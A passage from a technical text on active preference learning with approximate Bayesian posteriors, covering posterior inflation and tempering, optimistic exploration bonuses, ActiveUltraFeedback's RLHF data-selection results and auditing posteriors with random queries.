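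They ran 5,000 simulations with six options, three of them tied for best, and set $c = (1 + \log\log T)^2$. At 3,200 rounds, $c$ is about 9.5, which lowers the 84 per cent above to 63. The 95 per cent intervals from the inflated sampler covered the true value close to 95 per cent of the time, while those from ordinary Thompson sampling covered it clearly less often. Ordinary Thompson sampling also produced too many false positives in a test of whether two equally good options differed.

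An exact Bayesian posterior doesn't need this repair, since the selection probabilities cancel out of it. The result matters to a designer who wants to report a conventional interval. It doesn't cover linear rewards, where an answer about one option also gives information about others.

### When inflation changes nothing

Information-gain selection makes no random draws, so it can't benefit from optimistic ones. In the Gaussian version of the two-weight example, a question about a weight with variance $v$ scores $\frac12\log_2(1 + v/4)$. Multiplying all the variances by the same number greater than 1 raises every score but doesn't change their order.

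Under the faulty posterior, which puts the speed variance at 0.5 instead of 4, fourfold inflation raises the score of the speed question from 0.085 to 0.292 bits and that of the clearance question from 0.161 to 0.500. The system still asks about clearance and gains 0.161 bits, when asking about speed would have gained 0.500. No amount of uniform inflation would change the choice here, whether the posterior is right or wrong, because the order of the questions depends only on their ratios of variance to noise, and inflation multiplies all of these equally. This would hold even if the questions had different noise levels.

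Changing the score to match a tempered posterior doesn't help either. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat design as a game in which an opponent may distort the assumed model, including its prior, within a fixed limit on Kullback-Leibler divergence. The best update against the worst distortion is the tempered posterior, and the matching score is a robust information gain that falls to zero as $\alpha$ does. For a Gaussian measurement, their formula gives $\frac12\log_2(1 + \alpha v/4)$. This lowers the scores, whereas inflation raises them, but it also leaves their order unchanged.

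#### Batches

Inflation can change the choice when the system picks several questions together. When it jointly scores the batch of two from the previous section under the faulty posterior, it asks about clearance twice unless $c$ exceeds 4, in which case it asks one question about each weight. With a wider posterior, the first answer removes more of the uncertainty about its weight, so a second question about that weight adds less compared with a question about something else.

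With the accurate posterior, the switch from two speed questions to one of each comes earlier, at $c = 3$. When $c$ is above 4, inflation therefore has the same effect as a rule against repeats in this example, gaining 0.37 bits when the posterior is wrong and losing 0.13 when it is right. When $c$ is between 3 and 4, inflation still loses 0.13 bits when the posterior is right but gains nothing when it is wrong.

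#### Tempering and overcounted answers

Tempering can change the ranking of single questions, even in a Gaussian model, because it widens the posterior most where there are data. This suits an approximation that gives answers too much weight. The shortcut in *RewardUQ*, for example, gives every comparison at least four times the weight it should have.

Suppose the system starts with the correct variances, 4 for speed and 1 for clearance, and then counts one answer about speed four times. The exact variance for speed is now 2, but the system has 0.8. It therefore asks about clearance next and gains 0.161 bits, when a question about speed would have gained 0.292. Tempering the likelihood with $\alpha = 1/4$ restores the variance of 2, and the system asks about speed. Inflating both variances by 4 gives 3.2 for speed and 4 for clearance, so the system still asks about clearance.

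The advantage of tempering disappears over 20 questions. Overcounting loses only 0.01 bits out of 2.64, because the system splits its questions 10 and 10 instead of 12 and 8. Tempering an accurate posterior loses 0.10 bits, because the system then asks 16 questions about speed. Over the whole series, tempering is worthwhile only if the chance of overcounting is above about 90 per cent.

### Yes-or-no answers can reverse the ranking

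The Gaussian score depends only on variance. With a yes-or-no answer, the score also depends on the expected gap in reward between the options, so inflating the posterior can change which question is chosen.

Consider a probit model, in which a person facing a reward gap $z$ picks the first option with probability $\Phi(z)$. If the posterior for the gap has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the closed-form approximation by Houlsby and colleagues is

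$$I \approx h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{k}{\sqrt{v+k^2}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(v+k^2)}\right), \qquad k^2 = \frac{\pi \ln 2}{2} \approx 1.09,$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits. The subtracted term approximates the entropy that would remain if we knew the reward.

| Question | Mean gap | Variance | Entropy of predicted answer | Entropy if reward known | Score (bits) |
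|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.172 |
| B | 2 | 1.3 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.156 |
| A, inflated fourfold | 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.406 |
| B, inflated fourfold | 2 | 5.2 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.441 |

At first B scores lower than A because the system gives one answer to B a probability of 91 per cent. Inflation reduces that to 79 per cent, which adds 0.29 bits to the entropy of the predicted answer and barely changes the subtracted term. A's predicted answer is already evenly split, so its entropy cannot rise, and A's score increases only because the subtracted term falls by 0.23 bits. B overtakes A once the inflation factor passes about 1.7.

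So inflation favours questions whose answers the system predicts confidently. An overconfident posterior causes the system to wrongly neglect these questions, but switching from A to B helps only if the system was overconfident about B. The next table gives the exact scores under four possibilities, and the last column shows the gain from asking B instead of A.

| Exact variances | A | B | Effect of switching to B |
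|---|---|---|---|
| As the system believes | 0.172 | 0.156 | −0.016 |
| Both four times larger | 0.406 | 0.441 | +0.034 |
| Only A's four times larger | 0.406 | 0.156 | −0.250 |
| Only B's four times larger | 0.172 | 0.441 | +0.268 |

If the only possible error is that both variances are four times too small, the break-even probability is 32 per cent. Errors confined to one question matter far more, and uniform inflation does not identify which question is affected. The errors that Foong and colleagues found in variational inference and dropout were uneven in this way.

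Inflation also works only if the networks in an ensemble disagree at least a little. If they all make identical predictions, their spread is zero, and multiplying it by four leaves it at zero.

### Experiments with wider and sharper posteriors

Li and Luo tested tempering in Bayesian optimisation, where a learner uses a Gaussian-process model to search for the highest point of an unknown function. They ran 61 benchmark problems with heavy noise, using five random seeds for each, and adjusted $\alpha$ as the data came in. With expected improvement, a rule that favours points likely to beat the current best by a wide margin, tempering ended closer to the optimum on 39 problems and further away on 17. When the noise was larger near the optimum, it ended closer on 36 and further away on 18. In nine of twelve combinations of noise and selection rule, tempering helped on more problems than it hurt,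 and in one the counts were equal. Results were mixed when the noise had heavy tails, which suggests that tempering helps with overconfidence but doesn't replace a better noise model.

Tempering helped in a small example where the function has two equally high peaks and the learner chooses points likely to improve on the current best. After ten iterations with $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner had sampled near a peak and its best observation was 0.97. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or 1, its best was still 0.82. But Li and Luo's theory gives a reason not to temper too much. Lower values of $\alpha$ shrink the part of the regret bound that comes from noise but increase the part that comes from pulling the estimate towards the prior.

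These rules compare a point's estimated value with the current best, so they use the posterior's mean as well as its width, and tempering changes both. The benefits don't carry over directly to information-gain selection.

Sharper posteriors sometimes perform better. *Priors Matter* (2025) raised a Bayesian agent's posterior to powers above 1, deliberately understating its uncertainty. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, sharper posteriors were associated with higher performance across five settings and 40 seeds. The agent used its posterior both to explore and to predict rewards, so better predictions may have outweighed worse exploration. Earlier work attributes the same effect in image classifiers to badly chosen priors. If that explanation is right, widening the posterior would give those priors more influence.

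For reward-model ensembles, the closest method is in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which multiplies the standard deviation across reward heads by a constant to set upper and lower bounds on each reply's reward. The constant affects which pairs are chosen only when the selection rule combines this spread with the estimated reward, because ranking pairs by spread alone gives the same order for any constant.

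*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) targets miscalibration in particular places by first querying the items with the largest estimated calibration error, using the model's uncertainty only to break ties. It estimates an item's error by comparing the model's prediction with the actual labels of items that had similar predictions. This could catch overconfidence that uniform widening treats too crudely, but it would miss the robot's confusion of slowness with clearance. Every past comparison in which the slow motion was also the clear one came out as predicted, so a 90 per cent prediction for the question that would separate the two explanations looks well calibrated.

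### Widening for the choice or for the estimate

A system can use a widened posterior to pick questions and the ordinary one to learn from the answers. In Yan and Zhong's version of this, inflation affects only which option the learner tries, and the final estimate is the plain average. The only loss from widening is then the information given up by asking different questions.

Tempering the final estimate also shifts its value. With $\alpha = 1/4$, 20 answers about speed count as 5, which moves the estimate in the first table from 1.90 to 1.67. If the posterior was accurate, this shift only makes the estimate worse. If the approximation did count every answer four times, the final estimate needs the same correction as the scores. Inflating a Gaussian at the end is milder, because it doesn't change the estimated weights and only makes predictions less confident.

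Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the likelihood with a loss function when updating and derive a matching information gain for choosing experiments. They found that this can make results more robust to outliers and wrong assumptions about noise. Changing both steps makes sense when the answer model is at fault, because the learner would otherwise misinterpret even the answers to well-chosen queries.

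A system that updates its previous approximation also has to keep the widened copy separate from it. If the system inflates the variance by a factor of $c$ after every answer and carries the result forward, old answers gradually lose their weight. In the Gaussian example with noise variance 4, the inflated variance converges to $4(c-1)$ rather than zero under repeated questions about one weight. This limit is 0.4 with 10 per cent inflation per answer, and 12 with $c = 4$, which is three times the speed weight's initial variance.

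## Optimistic exploration bonuses

Inflating the covariance makes some of a learner's random draws optimistic. A learner can also be optimistic without random draws, by adding a bonus to each option's estimated value that grows with the uncertainty about it. When the learner tries an option because of its bonus, it either finds that the option is good or collects data that lower the estimate and the bonus. However, the bonus requires a measure of uncertainty, which usually comes from the same approximate posterior that may be wrong.

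### Bounds for an option and for a pair

Let $\hat r(a)$ be the estimated reward of option $a$ and $s(a)$ the standard deviation that the posterior reports for it. The upper and lower confidence bounds are

$$U(a) = \hat r(a) + k\,s(a), \qquad L(a) = \hat r(a) - k\,s(a),$$

where the constant $k$ sets the degree of optimism. *ActiveUltraFeedback* gets both from its ensemble of reward heads. For a pair, it puts one option at the top of its range and the other at the bottom. With $\sigma$ the Bradley-Terry curve, the highest and lowest plausible probabilities that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ are

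$$\bar P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(U(a) - L(b)\big), \qquad \underline P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(L(a) - U(b)\big).$$

These pair bounds can be far too wide because they ignore what the two options have in common. In the two-weight example, suppose two motions both have five units of speed, but one has an extra unit of clearance. Each motion's reward has a standard deviation of about 10, almost all from the speed weight. Speed cancels in the comparison, so the gap has a standard deviation of only 1, but with $k = 1$ the pair bounds allow it to vary by about 20 in either direction.

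Ensembles have a version of this problem too. Adding a constant to all of a head's rewards changes none of its predicted answers, so the heads' rewards can drift apart even when their predictions agree. *ActiveUltraFeedback* trains the heads with a penalty that keeps rewards near zero, so that the spread in rewards reflects differences in their predictions.

With a linear reward, one can bound the gap directly. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, describe the usual bonus for a pair whose features differ by $x$:

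$$\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}, \qquad \text{typically with } \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top,$$

where the $x_i$ are the feature differences in past questions and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The bonus is large for comparisons unlike those the learner has already made.

### Information, regret and training signal

A designer can use the same bounds for quite different purposes. Suppose a system has four replies to a prompt:

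| Reply | Estimated reward | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | −1.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 |

To gain information, the system can pick the pair with the widest range of plausible answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* calls this rule InfoMax, which maximises $\bar P - \underline P$. Here InfoMax picks C and D, because the probability that a person prefers C could be anywhere from 12 to 98 per cent. The infomax rule of Dwaracherla and colleagues used a variance instead of this range.

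To keep regret low, the system should show only replies that might be the best, which are A and B. MaxMinLCB does this by picking the reply with the best worst-case comparison, then the rival most likely to beat it. Double Thompson sampling also picks A and B, because neither C nor D ranks first under any rewards drawn from within the bounds.

The third purpose is to find two replies that differ greatly in quality, which may help train a language model. DeltaUCB maximises $\bar P$ alone and picks A and D. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) is the randomised version and takes the best reply in one draw and the worst in another.

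Asking a person to choose between A and D is a poor way to learn the reward. If the averaged prediction is that the person will choose A 98 per cent of the time, the answer carries at most 0.14 bits. DeltaUCB is optimistic about the size of the gap, but this doesn't protect against ignorance of the person's tastes.

### A bonus with the same error as the posterior

In the two-weight example, the faulty posterior has a smaller standard deviation for the speed weight (0.71) than for the clearance weight (1), so a bonus proportional to the standard deviation favours the clearance question, as plain selection does. Raising $k$ doesn't change the order, just as uniform inflation didn't.

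A bonus that counts questions doesn't have this weakness. Suppose the robot adds $0.1/\sqrt{1+n}$ bits to each question's reported gain, where $n$ is the number of earlier questions about the same weight. Suppose also that the posterior is stuck, so the reported gain for speed is always zero. After the robot has asked about clearance seven times, that question's total score has fallen to 0.098 bits. The speed question still scores 0.1 bits, all from the bonus, so the robot asks about speed next.

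The table gives the total information from 20 questions, in bits. In the last two columns, the pool has 98 more questions, each about a different feature that the person is known not to care about.

| Rule | Sound posterior | Stuck posterior | Sound, 98 useless | Stuck, 98 useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain selection | 2.64 | 1.29 | 2.64 | 1.29 |
| With count bonus | 2.64 | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0.80 |

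When the pool contains just the two useful questions, the bonus repairs most of the damage from a faulty posterior and does no harm when the posterior is sound. Adding 98 useless questions makes the bonus harmful whether or not the posterior is sound, because every feature the robot has never asked about gets the full bonus. Random questions and diversity requirements had the same problem with this pool. A count bonus works only if the list of features is short or already filtered for relevance.

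When questions involve several features at once, the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the robot has already asked about each combination of features. Suppose the robot has asked ten questions, each comparing a motion with another that was one unit faster and one unit closer to obstacles. With $\lambda = 1$, the pair bonus for another such question is 0.31. The bonus is 1.41 for a question comparing a motion with another that is one unit slower and one unit closer to obstacles, which would help separate a preference for slowness from a preference for clearance.

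This bonus uses neither the answers nor the approximate posterior. Near indifference, $\Sigma$ is proportional to the precision matrix of an exact posterior whose prior treats all features alike. The bonus therefore still relies on an approximation. It is cruder than the approximate posterior, which may understate uncertainty, but it always accounts for which comparisons have not been made.

That only works with fixed features. If a neural reward model's features change as it trains, old and new questions can't be counted in the same coordinates. Freezing the network below the last layer solves this, but if the frozen features don't distinguish slowness from clearance, a bonus computed from them can't either.

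### Shifting the quantile

Another kind of upper bound uses a quantile of the posterior instead of a number of standard deviations. In round $t$, the Bayesian upper confidence bound rule gives each option a value that its average reward has about a $1/t$ chance of exceeding, and picks the option with the highest value. In round 1,000, the choice depends on the top 0.1% of each option's posterior, so a tiny error there can change which option the rule picks.

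Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, construct a case in which a small error in the posterior makes the learner keep choosing the worse of two options. Each option either succeeds or fails. The posterior for the better option is exact, but the posterior for the worse one has about 1 per cent of its probability moved to values above the better option's bound. The learner's bound in round $t$ is the value that cuts off the top $1/t$ of the posterior. From about round 100 onwards, the top $1/t$ of the worse option's posterior lies entirely within the misplaced 1 per cent, so the learner picks that option every time. Thompson sampling with the same posterior would make this mistake only about once in a hundred rounds.

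The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the exact posterior to this approximation (the case $\alpha = 1$) is only about 0.01, but the divergence in the other direction grows without limit as data rule out the high values. Limiting only the second divergence would still allow the opposite failure, in which the approximation could cut off the top of the better option's posterior and the learner might then never try that option, as in the second theorem of Phan and colleagues.

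#### Error limits on both sides

Suppose the alpha-divergence is at most 0.5 both at $\alpha = 2$ and at $\alpha = -1$. Let $\tau$ be the probability that the approximate posterior puts above some bound. The exact probability above the same bound must then satisfy

$$\frac{\tau^2}{2} \;\le\; \text{exact probability} \;\le\; \sqrt{2\tau}.$$

The upper bound protects the best option. In round 1,000, the ordinary rule is meant to leave a probability of 0.1 per cent above the bound, but the exact probability may be as high as 4.5 per cent, in which case the bound isn't optimistic enough. Huang and colleagues correct this by moving the quantile further out. With these two values of $\alpha$, the tail should be $1/t^2$ instead of $1/t$. In round 1,000 that is one in a million, and the exact probability above the bound is at most 0.14 per cent.

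The lower limit stops a poor option from looking good forever. As data accumulate, the exact posterior probability that the option's average reward lies well above its true value shrinks exponentially. Since $\tau$ can't exceed the square root of twice that probability, the misplaced probability must shrink too.

The revised version of the paper calls this rule the enhanced Bayesian upper confidence bound. Its regret grows only with $\log T$, the best possible rate, however large the two error limits are, but with a larger constant than the exact rule's. With limits at 2 and $-1$, the guarantee allows four times as many tries of a worse option as under the exact rule. For success rates of 0.7 and 0.3 over 10,000 rounds, the leading term rises from 27 tries to 109. Without the shift, the analysis guarantees only regret of order $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors.

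In simulations with those success rates, Huang and colleagues mixed the exact posterior with one that gave the data half or double weight. The faulty part made up 70 to 90 per cent of the mixture. The enhanced rule had lower regret than both the ordinary one and Thompson sampling, although each comparison used the average of only ten runs. In the constructed cases where only one divergence is bounded, the enhanced rule failed, as did the others.

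The theorem covers success-or-failure rewards and treats every option separately. For linear rewards, later work by Huang and colleagues improves the bound for this kind of rule from order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ to the optimal $d\sqrt T$ when the distributions belong to a class they call well-behaved.

Neither result helps an ensemble of five networks. The theorem for separate options requires an approximate posterior that gives some probability to every range of values, but an ensemble puts all its probability on five points. Moving the quantile further out therefore only returns the highest of the five values.

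### Building optimism into the posterior

The rules so far leave the posterior alone and add optimism when choosing. Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, instead puts the bonus into the fit. For each candidate reward function $f_\theta$, ordinary Thompson sampling penalises the squared error on the rewards seen so far. Feel-Good Thompson Sampling also credits $f_\theta$ for promising a high best reward:

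$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p_0(\theta)\, \exp\left(-\sum_{s} \Big[\eta\big(f_\theta(x_s,a_s) - r_s\big)^2 - \lambda \min\big(b,\, \max_a f_\theta(x_s,a)\big)\Big]\right).$$

Here $x_s$ is the situation in round $s$, $a_s$ is the chosen option, and $r_s$ is its reward. The constant $\eta$ weights the data, $\lambda$ weights the optimism, and $b$ caps the credit. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary posterior.

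Zhang motivates the change with an example. A safe option always gives a reward of 0.5, and all $N$ candidate reward functions predict this. Another option gives a reward of 1, but only the true candidate predicts it, while the rest predict 0.4 or less. Thompson sampling starts with equal probability on each candidate and picks the safe option unless it draws the true one. The safe option's reward fits all the candidates equally well, so observing it leaves their probabilities unchanged. With a million candidates, the learner takes a million rounds on average to try the better option.

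The added term breaks the tie because the true candidate's highest predicted value is 1, while the others' is 0.5. Each round multiplies the true candidate's odds against any other by $e^{\lambda/2}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it becomes as likely as all the others combined after about 276 rounds. The number of rounds needed now grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates rather than with the number itself. Zhang notes that starting with a large $\lambda$ and then decaying it would work even better here, but the theorems assume a fixed $\lambda$.

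With $K$ options and $N$ candidate reward functions, the regret bound is of order $\sqrt{KT \ln N}$. For linear rewards it is $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, without the extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in the bound for inflated Thompson sampling. Zhang assumes that rewards are bounded and that the model class contains either the true reward function or one within $\delta$ of it everywhere. If the class contains only an approximation, regret can keep growing in proportion to $T$, at a rate that depends on $\delta$.

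An average-case guarantee assumes the prior is correct, and it needs neither inflation nor a bonus. In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) prove average regret of order $\sqrt T$ for learning sequences of actions from comparisons, without a bonus. They too assume that the model class contains the truth, and also that it is closed under the update that computes the value of one step from the value of the next.

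#### When the fit is approximate

Zhang's guarantee assumes exact draws from the modified posterior. This posterior usually has no closed form, so in a simulation with 100 weights Zhang drew from it approximately, using noisy gradient steps. The added term still lowered average regret over 100 runs, but Zhang did not test a posterior that had lost a region.

If the approximation consists of a fixed set of samples, the new term can only reweight them. If all five samples favour slowness, for example, reweighting can't produce one that doesn't. Retraining the networks with the term in their loss could do more, since it would push each one towards high rewards that the data haven't ruled out. But it would push them all in a similar direction, and information-gain selection relies on differences between their predictions.

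If the variances are wrong, the term can add to the error. When the robot can set speed and clearance each one unit above or below their usual values, the best motion earns $|\omega_{\text{speed}}| + |\omega_{\text{clearance}}|$, so the term favours large weights of either sign. With no cap and with $\lambda$ summing to 1 over the rounds so far, the term raises the faulty posterior's mean square for the speed weight from 0.5 to 0.89 and for the clearance weight from 1 to 2.29, which widens the gap between them.

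#### Optimism with comparisons

Li and colleagues adapt the method to preference answers. In each round they draw two weight vectors, $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$, from separate posteriors, and show the person the option that each ranks highest. For the first draw, a past question with options $a^1$ and $a^2$ contributes the loss

$$\eta \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,\theta^\top(\phi(a^1) - \phi(a^2))}\right) - \mu \max_{a'} \theta^\top\big(\phi(a') - \phi(a^2)\big),$$

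where $\phi$ gives an option's features and $y$ is 1 if the person chose $a^1$ and $-1$ otherwise. The logarithm is the Bradley-Terry fit, and $\mu$ plays the part of $\lambda$. For the second draw, $a^1$ replaces $a^2$ in the last term.

The bonus depends on the best option's reward minus the rival's. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a reward function that rated every option ten points higher would fit the answers equally well. Without the subtraction, the higher ratings alone would give that function a large bonus. The subtraction also removes a cross term from the proof.

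Li and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $d\sqrt T$, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the reward is linear in known features, that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that the log of the prior doesn't change too steeply. On synthetic data, the method had much lower regret than four algorithms that use confidence bounds. The method also works with infinitely many options, because it only has to find the best option under each draw.

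#### Exploratory preference optimisation

Language models trained by DPO have no separate reward function in which to put a bonus. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which Tengyang Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts it in the training loss of the language model itself. Writing $r_\pi$ for the implicit reward defined earlier, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the method minimises

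$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_\pi(x_i, y_i^+) - r_\pi(x_i, y_i^-)\big) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i).$$

The first sum is the ordinary DPO loss on the preferred reply $y^+$ and the rejected reply $y^-$. The second sum lowers the probability of replies $\tilde y$ generated by the starting model, which leaves more probability for replies that the starting model rarely generates.

This bonus is closely related to the credit for a lead over a rival. For any reward function, the best achievable reward, after subtracting DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, exceeds the starting model's average reward by exactly $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_\pi]$. Lowering the log-probability of the starting model's replies therefore favours reward functions under which moving away from the starting model would gain a lot.

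For example, suppose the starting model writes reply A 90 per cent of the time and reply B 10 per cent, and no answers have been collected yet. A model that keeps these probabilities implies that the two replies are equally good. One that writes each reply half the time implies, with $\beta = 1$, that B's reward is 2.2 higher than A's. The DPO loss is the same for both models, but the added term favours the second, so the system tries B more often and can learn whether it is better.

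Even if the starting model seldom writes good replies, XPO is guaranteed to reach a nearly optimal model with a number of comparisons that grows polynomially with a measure of how hard the space of replies is to cover. This guarantee assumes that the model class contains the optimal model under the DPO penalty, that implicit rewards are bounded, and that the loss is minimised exactly.

XPO keeps no posterior, so posterior errors can't affect its queries. But it also can't identify which queries would be informative. Each query compares a reply from the current model with one from the starting model, and XPO relies on an optimistic exploration bonus to make the current model's reply worth asking about.

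### ActiveUltraFeedback

Regret guarantees help a preference learner only if low regret produces useful data. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, published at ICML 2026, tested whether it does. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open language models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters each wrote a reply. A selection rule then picked two replies, and a judge model, Qwen3-235B, scored them for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The reply with the higher average score became the preferred one. After every 64 prompts, the system updated its ensemble of reward heads.

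The researchers then trained two models on each finished data set. They scored the first, a reward model, on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a model picks the better reply. The second was an 8-billion-parameter language model trained with DPO, and its downstream score is an average across tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality. The table gives gains over the untrained starting model and the judge's average score, out of 5, for the replies in each data set.

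| Selection rule | RewardBench 2 gain | Downstream gain | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | 0.297 | 0.016 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 0.023 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.230 | 0.016 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| DRTS | 0.312 | 0.127 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.120 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| Judge's best and worst of 30 | 0.318 | 0.111 | 4.93 | 1.61 |

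The study treats differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 and below 0.008 downstream as noise. InfoMax's lead of 0.019 over random selection on RewardBench 2 is therefore not a clear improvement.

DeltaUCB's lead on RewardBench 2 is doubtful too. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, DeltaUCB averaged 0.282 and DRTS 0.277, about the same as random selection's 0.278 in the main comparison. The downstream gains held up much better, averaging 0.101 for DeltaUCB and 0.114 for DRTS, each with a standard deviation of 0.006. With either rule, training on 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs produced a better language model than training on 60,000 random ones. Much of the downstream gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, the test of general quality, where DeltaUCB gained 0.281 and random selection 0.077. DeltaUCB and random selection were about equal on following instructions.

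#### Regret-seeking rules and random selection

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent replies, as intended, but paired each with another excellent reply. The two replies in a pair therefore differed by less than 0.3 points on average, compared with almost 1 point for random pairs. A choice between two nearly equal replies gives a language model little to imitate or avoid. Bubeck and colleagues' result for bandits is consistent with this.

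InfoMax mostly chose replies from small, older models, because their quality was erratic and the ensemble's predictions for them were uncertain. Pairs of these replies may help train a reward model, but even the preferred replies averaged only 3.67, and DPO trained the language model to write more like them.

Replacing DPO with either of two other training methods made double Thompson sampling and random selection do much better relative to the other rules, but only with large data sets. Restricting the pool to the 15 largest models hurt DRTS substantially, whereas a pool of the five largest and five smallest nearly matched the full 30. This suggests that DRTS relies on having some bad replies, and a system that takes both replies from one well-trained model would have fewer of them.

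Optimism may have contributed little to DeltaUCB's success. Choosing the replies the judge scored highest and lowest gave a similar downstream gain without using uncertainty estimates, although it requires scoring all 30 replies. Most of the benefit seems to come from a large gap in quality between the two replies.

#### Posterior error and the choice of goal

The reward ensemble evidently distinguished strong replies from weak ones, so the poor results of the regret-seeking rules are not evidence of a bad posterior. DRTS and double Thompson sampling draw rewards in the same way from the same kind of ensemble. The main difference is that DRTS selects the reply with the lowest draw as its second reply, instead of the one with the highest. This change alone accompanied a rise in the downstream gain from 0.023 to 0.127.

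Still, distinguishing the best and worst of 30 such varied models is easy, and an ensemble could do it while badly misjudging its uncertainty about closer pairs. InfoMax depends on that uncertainty more than the other rules do. Its failure to clearly beat random selection might come from posterior error, pair bounds that ignore what the replies have in common, or a pool where random pairs were already informative. The experiment can't separate these causes because every rule used the same type of posterior. *ActiveUltraFeedback* can run with other uncertainty estimates, so one could keep InfoMax fixed and change only the posterior, as Zhou and Biyik did on the robot tasks.

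## Setting the strength of a hedge from the data

Every hedge has a parameter that sets its strength, such as the share of random questions, the weight on variety, the tempering power or the size of the bonus. Elsewhere in machine learning, a designer would try several values and keep the best. Hu and Mussmann point out that this is infeasible in active learning, because each value would need its own set of answers and the budget covers only one set.

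Default values don't transfer reliably either. Across their data sets, adding power-sampling noise raised the share of settings in which BALD was best or tied for best among Bayesian methods from 33 to 51 per cent, but lowered EPIG's share from 68 to 43 per cent. They suggest that the right amount of randomness depends on how strongly the answers to the top-scoring questions depend on one another, which varies between data sets.

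### Auditing the posterior with random questions

A designer can still use part of the one set of answers to check the posterior. The system draws some questions at random from the pool, keeps the answers out of the fit, and compares them with the posterior's predictions. Because chance picked the questions, the share predicted correctly is an unbiased estimate of accuracy over the whole pool. If the posterior gets 70 of 100 audit answers right, the standard error is

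$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046,$$

or 4.6 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 61 and 79 per cent. With only 10 audit answers, a quarter of a 40-question budget, the standard error is 14.5 points.

People answer inconsistently, so an accuracy of 70 per cent may be as good as any model can achieve. It is more useful to compare the observed accuracy with the accuracy the posterior implies, which is the average probability it assigns to the more likely answer to each query. If that average is 85 per cent and the observed accuracy is 70, the gap is more than three standard errors, and the posterior is overconfident. Smaller gaps take many more answers to detect, and a gap of 5 points reaches two standard errors only after about 340 answers.

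Answers to chosen questions are a poor substitute for answers to random ones when auditing the posterior. Van Tulder (2012), in *Sample reusability in importance-weighted active learning*, argues that every active strategy must undersample some areas, and errors there would hardly show. The system can also learn from the audit answers if it first records its prediction for each random question and compares it with the answer. Each answer then tests the posterior as it stood at that moment, so a designer who already mixes in random questions can run the audit without asking any more.

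#### Errors that an audit misses

An audit can easily miss an error confined to a small part of the pool, because few random questions would fall in that part and one or two surprising answers would be weak evidence of an error.

It can also miss an error that affects half the pool. In the two-weight example, both weights have a mean of zero, so each answer to the speed question has a 50 per cent chance under both the exact posterior, where the speed variance is 4, and the faulty one, where it is 0.5. Collecting one answer per person therefore can't distinguish the two posteriors, however many people answer.

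Pairs of answers can. If $z$ is the reward gap in the speed question, two answers from the same person agree with probability

$$1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))\big].$$

A person's two answers agree 70 per cent of the time if the variance in people's tastes about speed is 4, and 55 per cent of the time if it is 0.5. A larger variance means more people have strong tastes about speed, and those people answer consistently. With one pair of answers from each of 100 people, the difference between the two rates is about three standard errors.

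Pairs also reveal errors about how questions overlap. For example, the two questions that test slowness against clearance both have 90 and 10 per cent chances of the first option. Under the exact posterior, each answer has a 50 per cent chance, but the two answers have an 82 per cent chance of agreeing. An approximation that misses the overlap also gives each answer a 50 per cent chance but puts the chance of agreement at only 50 per cent, so single answers can't reveal the error. Random pairs from a large pool seldom overlap, so the designer would have to pick overlapping pairs on purpose.

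A failed audit doesn't identify the cause. An exact posterior computed with the wrong $\beta$ would also fail, and widening it might be the wrong fix.

### Choosing among rules as the answers arrive

A system can try several selection rules and favour those that seem to work, instead of judging the posterior. In *Active Learning by Learning*, Hsu and Lin (2015) treat each rule as an option in a bandit problem. Their method (ALBL) draws a rule, asks the question it suggests, retrains the model and uses the model's estimated accuracy as the reward.

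The bandit algorithm, Exp4.P, comes from Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2010), in *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees*. It keeps a weight $w_k$ for each of $K$ rules and picks rule $k$ with probability

$$p_k = (1 - K p_{\min})\,\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j} + p_{\min}.$$

After each of $T$ rounds it updates every weight:

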